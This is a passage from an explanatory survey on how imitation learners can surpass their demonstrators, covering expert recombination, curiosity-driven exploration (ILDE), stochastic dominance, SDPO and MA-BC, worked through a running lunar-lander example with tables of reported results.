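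But this rule can miss a good combination, because it compares experts as if each had to finish the task alone. Suppose that C's descent costs 5 instead of 11.5. C then has the lower total, 5.5, so the learner follows C from the start and never switches. Cheng and colleagues' preferred rule looks one decision ahead and assumes that the best expert takes over afterwards. If the descent is a single decision, the learner using this rule finds the combination of A's descent and C's touchdown, which costs 3.5. Neither rule is always better than the other, but both do at least as well as every expert. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) adds that different ways of breaking ties between experts can lead to different returns.

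Cheng and colleagues' practical algorithm, MAMBA, estimates these values by letting the learner start an attempt and having a randomly chosen expert finish it. This requires rewards and experts who can take over midway, but the learner doesn't need to see the experts' actions. On four simulated control tasks with partly trained policies as experts, adding strictly weaker experts to the best one could speed up learning. The benefit shrank in more complicated tasks, where the learner had to estimate more values from the same number of attempts. The experiments were set up much like ordinary reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement over the experts probably came from the learner's own trial and error.

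Even without rewards, a clone can outperform all of its demonstrators if each expert provides more of the demonstrations in the situations they handle best. Suppose one pilot lands well on 90% of windy days and 50% of calm days, and another has the opposite strengths. If the two kinds of day are equally common, each pilot succeeds 70% of the time overall. If each pilot flies 80% of the flights in the weather they handle better, a clone that can observe the wind succeeds $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%$ of the time, even without low-temperature sampling. If the pilots split the flights equally in both kinds of weather, the clone succeeds only 70% of the time.

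Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they proved that it can work only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is an expert's expected reward in situation $x$ and $g$ is that expert's share of the data there. Better experts must therefore tend to supply more of the data where they are better. In the experiments with fictional facts, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the trained model was almost perfectly accurate.

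Combining different experts' knowledge was harder. When an answer required linking two facts, each known to a different expert, a model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

### Exploring beyond the demonstrations

Recombination can't supply an action that nobody took. If every pilot stops correcting at an offset of 3, the recordings contain no finer correction to reuse, so the learner has to try things for itself. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, propose rewarding it for doing so. Their method, Imitation Learning with Double Exploration (ILDE), works as follows:

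1. Train a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Run the current policy, and train a discriminator to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.
3. Reward each step for resembling the demonstrations, for surprising the prediction model, and for reaching a state far from others in the recent data.
4. Update the policy with PPO, and repeat from step 2.

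The combined reward is

$$r_{\text{imitation}}(s,a) + \lambda\, r_{\text{curiosity}}(s,a) + \log(1 + d(s)),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on curiosity and $d(s)$ is the distance from a state to one of its nearest neighbours, measured on a compressed description of the states. The curiosity reward is the model's prediction error, so it is high for transitions unlike those in the demonstrations. The distance term encourages the learner to cover many different states. Because of the curiosity term, copying the expert perfectly is no longer the learner's goal, even in theory.

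Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games. The expert was a policy trained with PPO on the true score, and the learner received only the first tenth or so of what a short recording could offer: 10% of the expert's play up to its first lost life. These are the average scores over ten random seeds:

| Game | Expert | Imitation reward only | Curiosity only | ILDE without imitation reward | ILDE |
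|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 8,524 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 72,381 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 25,203 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
| Q*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 76,491 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 20,935 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 542 | 16,526 | 25,361 |

ILDE beat the expert in every game, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score. But curiosity alone averaged 4.87 times the expert's score, and ILDE without the imitation reward averaged 4.71 times. Imitation alone averaged 0.37 times. Rewarding resemblance to the expert therefore contributed little to the improvement. The demonstrations still shaped the curiosity reward, because the prediction model learned from them. Testing a learner with no demonstrations would have shown how much that mattered. Scores also varied widely between seeds.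 On Q*bert, ILDE's standard deviation was 75,310, larger than its average score, so small differences between the variants are weak evidence.

ILDE's reward does not measure whether new behaviour is better. The method relies on novelty coinciding with progress, as it often does in games where a player has to survive and advance to see anything new. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and say that the results do not come only from extrapolating the expert's intentions. On four simulated robot tasks, where novelty is a poorer guide to progress, ILDE's advantage over curiosity alone was smaller, with scores of 998 and 997 on one task, Walker.

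Zhao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee has the same limit. They show that a version of their algorithm approaches the best policy for the combined objective of imitation and curiosity, but that policy may not maximize the true return. They also note that the analysis doesn't directly cover the version they tested.

Novelty could easily mislead a learner in a landing task, because the prediction error may be larger for a craft that tumbles in a way no pilot ever did than for one that settles gently onto the pad. MinSubFI also tries actions that the pilots never took, but its cost features can identify a correction below an offset of 3 as an improvement. Curiosity might lead a learner to try the same correction, but it would reward an equally unfamiliar crash just as much.

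## Demonstrators whose standards conflict

Exploration can only find landings that are physically possible. Suppose the lander can no longer get the sum of its offset and roughness below 6, and only two recordings remain, A = (2, 4) and B = (4, 2). A landing no worse than either recording on any feature would need an offset and a roughness of at most 2 each. Their sum would be at most 4, which the lander can't achieve. The only possible landing that is no worse than A on both features is now A itself, and the same goes for B.

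The learner can compromise at (3, 3), which is further from the pad than A and rougher than B. It can also land like A half the time and like B the other half, which preserves both styles. Both policies have the same expected features, so matching average features does not favor either one.

Subdominance, the measure that Shah and colleagues minimise, scores each landing separately, so it doesn't favour the mixture either. If the learner sums over the features and also chooses its own hinge slopes, it may ignore one pilot's standard altogether. The compromise scores 2 at best. A landing at (0, 6), rougher than anything either pilot flew, scores 1, because it beats both recordings on offset by the full margin and the learner can set the slope on roughness to zero.

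### Comparing distributions instead of averages

*First-order stochastic dominance* compares how often two policies achieve each level of cost. Let $X$ be the cost of a random run by the learner and $Y$ the cost of a randomly chosen demonstration. The learner dominates if

$$P(X \le c) \ge P(Y \le c) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

For offset alone, the probabilities are as follows:

| | Offset at most 2 | Offset at most 3 | Offset at most 4 |
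|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations A and B | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always (3, 3) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Half like A, half like B | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The compromise has the same mean offset as the demonstrations, but its offset is never as low as 2, so it doesn't dominate them. The demonstrations don't dominate it either, because they achieve an offset of 3 or less only half the time. Many pairs of policies are incomparable in this way. *Beyond Expectations*, a paper on stochastic dominance in machine learning, gives this as one reason the idea has been little used there, since a partial order can't serve as a general standard of the best policy.

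$c$ can also stand for an aspiration level. Dominance then means that the learner is at least as likely as a random demonstration to meet any threshold. This is a natural goal when thresholds are unknown, but a modest one, because an exact copy of the demonstrations always meets this goal. If landing C were still in the data, a learner could land at (6, 6) a third of the time and still meet it.

### Pairing each run with a demonstration

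Farajzadeh and colleagues' basic aim in pluralistic imitation is stochastic dominance. They seek it across a range of reward functions because the demonstrators' own rewards are unknown. For their objective, they match the learner's runs to demonstrations and score the resulting pairs.

The matching comes from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. With $N$ runs $\xi_i$ and $N$ demonstrations $\tilde\xi_j$, it amounts to finding the one-to-one pairing $m$ that minimises

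$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N d\big(\xi_i, \tilde\xi_{m(i)}\big),$$

where $d$ is the penalty for a pair. To see what pairing adds, let the penalty be the amount by which the learner is worse, summed over the features on which it is worse. Take two runs from each policy:

| Learner's two runs | Average over all pairs | Average over the best pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Both at (3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Both like A | 1 | 1 |
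| One like A, one like B | 1 | 0 |

Without pairing, all three policies look equally good, because the mixture's A-like run loses to B and its B-like run loses to A. Pairing compares each run only with the demonstration it resembles. If every pair has a penalty of zero, the learner also stochastically dominates the demonstrations for any non-negative weights. For any cost threshold, each demonstration below it is paired with a run whose cost is no higher, so at least as many runs as demonstrations fall below the threshold.

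On a single scale, the pairing can be found by sorting both lists and matching items of equal rank. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses this one-dimensional form of optimal transport to make a language model's rewards for preferred answers dominate its rewards for rejected ones. Sorting isn't enough for the landings, because A ranks first by offset and B ranks first by roughness. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu) instead uses stochastic dominance to learn a distribution of rewards from an expert's recordings, along with policies that take risk into account.

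### Improving a policy for everyone who ranks it

Pairing runs with demonstrations still requires a way to score each pair. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) replaces that score with people's rankings. The method starts from an existing policy, and several users rank samples of its output. Most methods that learn from such rankings fit one reward function to all of them, so the majority's preferences can override everyone else's.

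The SDPO method looks for a new policy that is at least as good as the old one for each user separately. This means that the new policy's expected reward is at least as high as the old one's under every reward function that agrees with the user's ranking of outputs. Equivalently, for every $k$, the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to produce one of the user's top $k$ outputs. The method doesn't have to estimate how much better one output is than another.

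SDPO may move probability from one output to another only if no user ranks the second output lower. Suppose a policy lands at A, B, (3, 3) and a poor (5, 5) a quarter of the time each. A's pilot ranks the landings by offset and B's pilot by roughness:

- A's pilot: A, (3, 3), B, (5, 5)
- B's pilot: B, (3, 3), A, (5, 5)

Both pilots put (5, 5) last, so its 25% can go to any of the others. SDPO goes through the users in random order and gives each one's favourite the probability of all outputs that everyone ranks below it. The 25% goes to A if A's pilot comes first and to B otherwise, so A and B average 37.5% each. The landing at (3, 3) keeps its 25%, because moving it to either A or B would harm the other's pilot. SDPO then trains the policy to make outputs with a high target probability more likely.

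If the policy had started with only A, B and (3, 3), SDPO could not have changed anything. Each additional user with different tastes can rule out more moves, much as each additional demonstration makes Pareto dominance harder to achieve.

Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a task in which a learner pushes a simulated robot across a plane to a goal. Two simulated rankers preferred short paths, but one wanted to avoid certain gray regions and the other was indifferent to them. The initial policy was cloned from demonstrations that reflected both preferences. SDPO was compared with two other methods. The reward model optimised a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, while self-play preference optimisation (SPO) learned from comparisons without assuming a reward.

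| | Reward model | SPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward, ranker 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Change in reward, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Change in combined reward | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Runs paired with a worse initial run, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs paired with a worse initial run, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Wins against a random initial run, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
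| Wins against a random initial run, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

The changes in reward are measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. Only SDPO increased reward for both rankers. The reward model's policy collapsed to a single kind of path. SPO produced both kinds but seldom avoided the gray regions, so ranker 2 was presumably the one who wanted to avoid them. SDPO produced both kinds of path and a range of trade-offs between them.

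The pairing rows show how many of 100 new runs can each be paired with a different initial run that the ranker likes less. An unchanged policy would average about 92 pairs, because two samples differ by chance. So 98.8% is good evidence that SDPO didn't harm ranker 2, but weak evidence of how much it helped. The win rates are more informative, because an unchanged policy would win 50% of the time.

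SDPO protected ranker 2 but improved the combined reward by only 1.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for SPO. Ranker 1 gained about a third as much from SDPO as from SPO. Someone who cares about the total would choose SPO. The reward model is a weak baseline here, since it had the true rewards and still improved their combination the least, which suggests poor training more than a flaw in combining rewards. The evidence also comes from one small task with two simulated rankers.

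### One policy for each expert

The mixture in the landing example chooses a pilot at the start and copies that pilot until landing. An ordinary clone of the pooled recordings may switch between pilots mid-flight. Suppose each flight has two decisions, and the craft's state at the second doesn't reveal what happened at the first. A's pilot descends steeply both times, B's pilot descends gently both times, and switching between the two spoils the approach, so the craft lands at (5, 5). A clone that copies the average action probabilities descends steeply half the time and gently half the time at each decision. It lands like A in a quarter of its flights, like B in another quarter and at (5, 5) in the other half, for an average of (4, 4). Always landing at (3, 3) would be better on both features.

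Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, proved that this problem can persist however much data the clone has. They assume that every expert is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no policy could improve on the expert in one objective without doing worse in another. In the task they construct for the proof, another policy beats the pooled clone on every objective by at least a third of the highest possible return. They give the example of one driver who prioritises speed and another safety. A clone of both might drive fast in some situations and cautiously in others, and serve neither goal well.

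Training a separate clone for each expert avoids this but wastes data, because experts with different goals may still act alike in many states. Their method, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), keeps the separate clones and lets them share what they can:

1. Find every state in which two experts took different actions.
2. Set aside all the recordings of those states, and pool the rest.
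3. For each expert, train a clone on the pooled data plus all of that expert's own recordings.

Let $N$ be the total number of recorded state-action pairs and $N_\ell$ the number from expert $\ell$. If the experts agree in $S_{\text{same}}$ states and differ in $S_{\text{diff}}$, the clone of expert $\ell$ falls short of Pareto optimality by at most an amount proportional to

$$C_\ell\,\frac{S_{\text{same}}}{N} + \frac{S_{\text{diff}}}{N_\ell}.$$

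The factor $C_\ell$ measures how much more often expert $\ell$ visits some shared state than the experts do on average. It equals 1 if they all visit the shared states equally often. In that case, with 1,000 states, 50 points of disagreement and ten experts who each supply 5,000 pairs, the expression is 0.029, compared with 0.2 for a clone trained on one expert alone. The advantage disappears if the other experts never visit a state that expert $\ell$ relies on. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also proved that no method that learns only from recordings and returns a policy for each expert can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

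The experiments tested MA-BC on three small simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each and two experts who each cared about a single objective. The pooled clone never converged to Pareto-optimal behaviour, while the separate clones and MA-BC both did, and MA-BC needed less data than the separate clones.

In a fourth task, a simulated drone learned from one expert who favoured speed and another who favoured saving energy. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so this version of MA-BC shares recordings from similar states if the actions are also similar. A loose definition of "similar" helped when data was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful, because the extra recordings made the clone act more like the wrong expert. This version has no guarantee, and it used the experts' true control rules to decide how similar two actions had to be. Someone with only recordings would have to estimate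 that.

MA-BC requires each recording to be labelled with the expert who supplied it, although Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that has to infer this. For satisficers, the assumption of Pareto optimality matters more. A and B both meet it if the lowest reachable total is 6, but neither does with the original lowest total of 3. In that case, MA-BC would still reproduce A for one pilot and B for the other, even though a landing at (1.5, 1.5) is better than both.

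### Who ends up with which landing

A mixture preserves both styles but doesn't match each style to the person who wants it. Half of the flights for A's pilot will land like B, twice as far from the pad as any landing that pilot demonstrated. Stochastic dominance permits this because it compares the learner with a random draw from all the recordings, half of which are B's.

Whether the mixture or the compromise is better depends on how strict the pilots are. Suppose A's pilot has a limit on offset only and B's pilot has the same limit on roughness only. Each pilot would then accept the following shares of landings:

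| Limit (must stay below) | Always (3, 3) | Half like A, half like B | Separate policy for each pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The recordings can't settle the choice between compromising and mixing, but asking each pilot about a landing at (3, 3) could.

Mixing can also give worse average results than a compromise. If the physical limit were a curve, with offset times roughness at least 8, A and B would still be on it, and so would a landing at about (2.83, 2.83), which beats the mixture's average of (3, 3) on both features. A pilot who cares about average results over many flights would want the compromise, while one who rejects any offset above 2.5 would still prefer the mixture.

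When the learner knows who it is flying for, separate policies are the best option in every row of the table. They don't help if both pilots are aboard the same craft, or if a single decision affects many people, but the learner can still record the disagreement. Halpern et al. (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a set of reward functions instead of one, so that for any two responses the share of functions that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If the pilots were evenly split between two landings, half of the functions would score each landing higher, and someone would still have to decide how to land.
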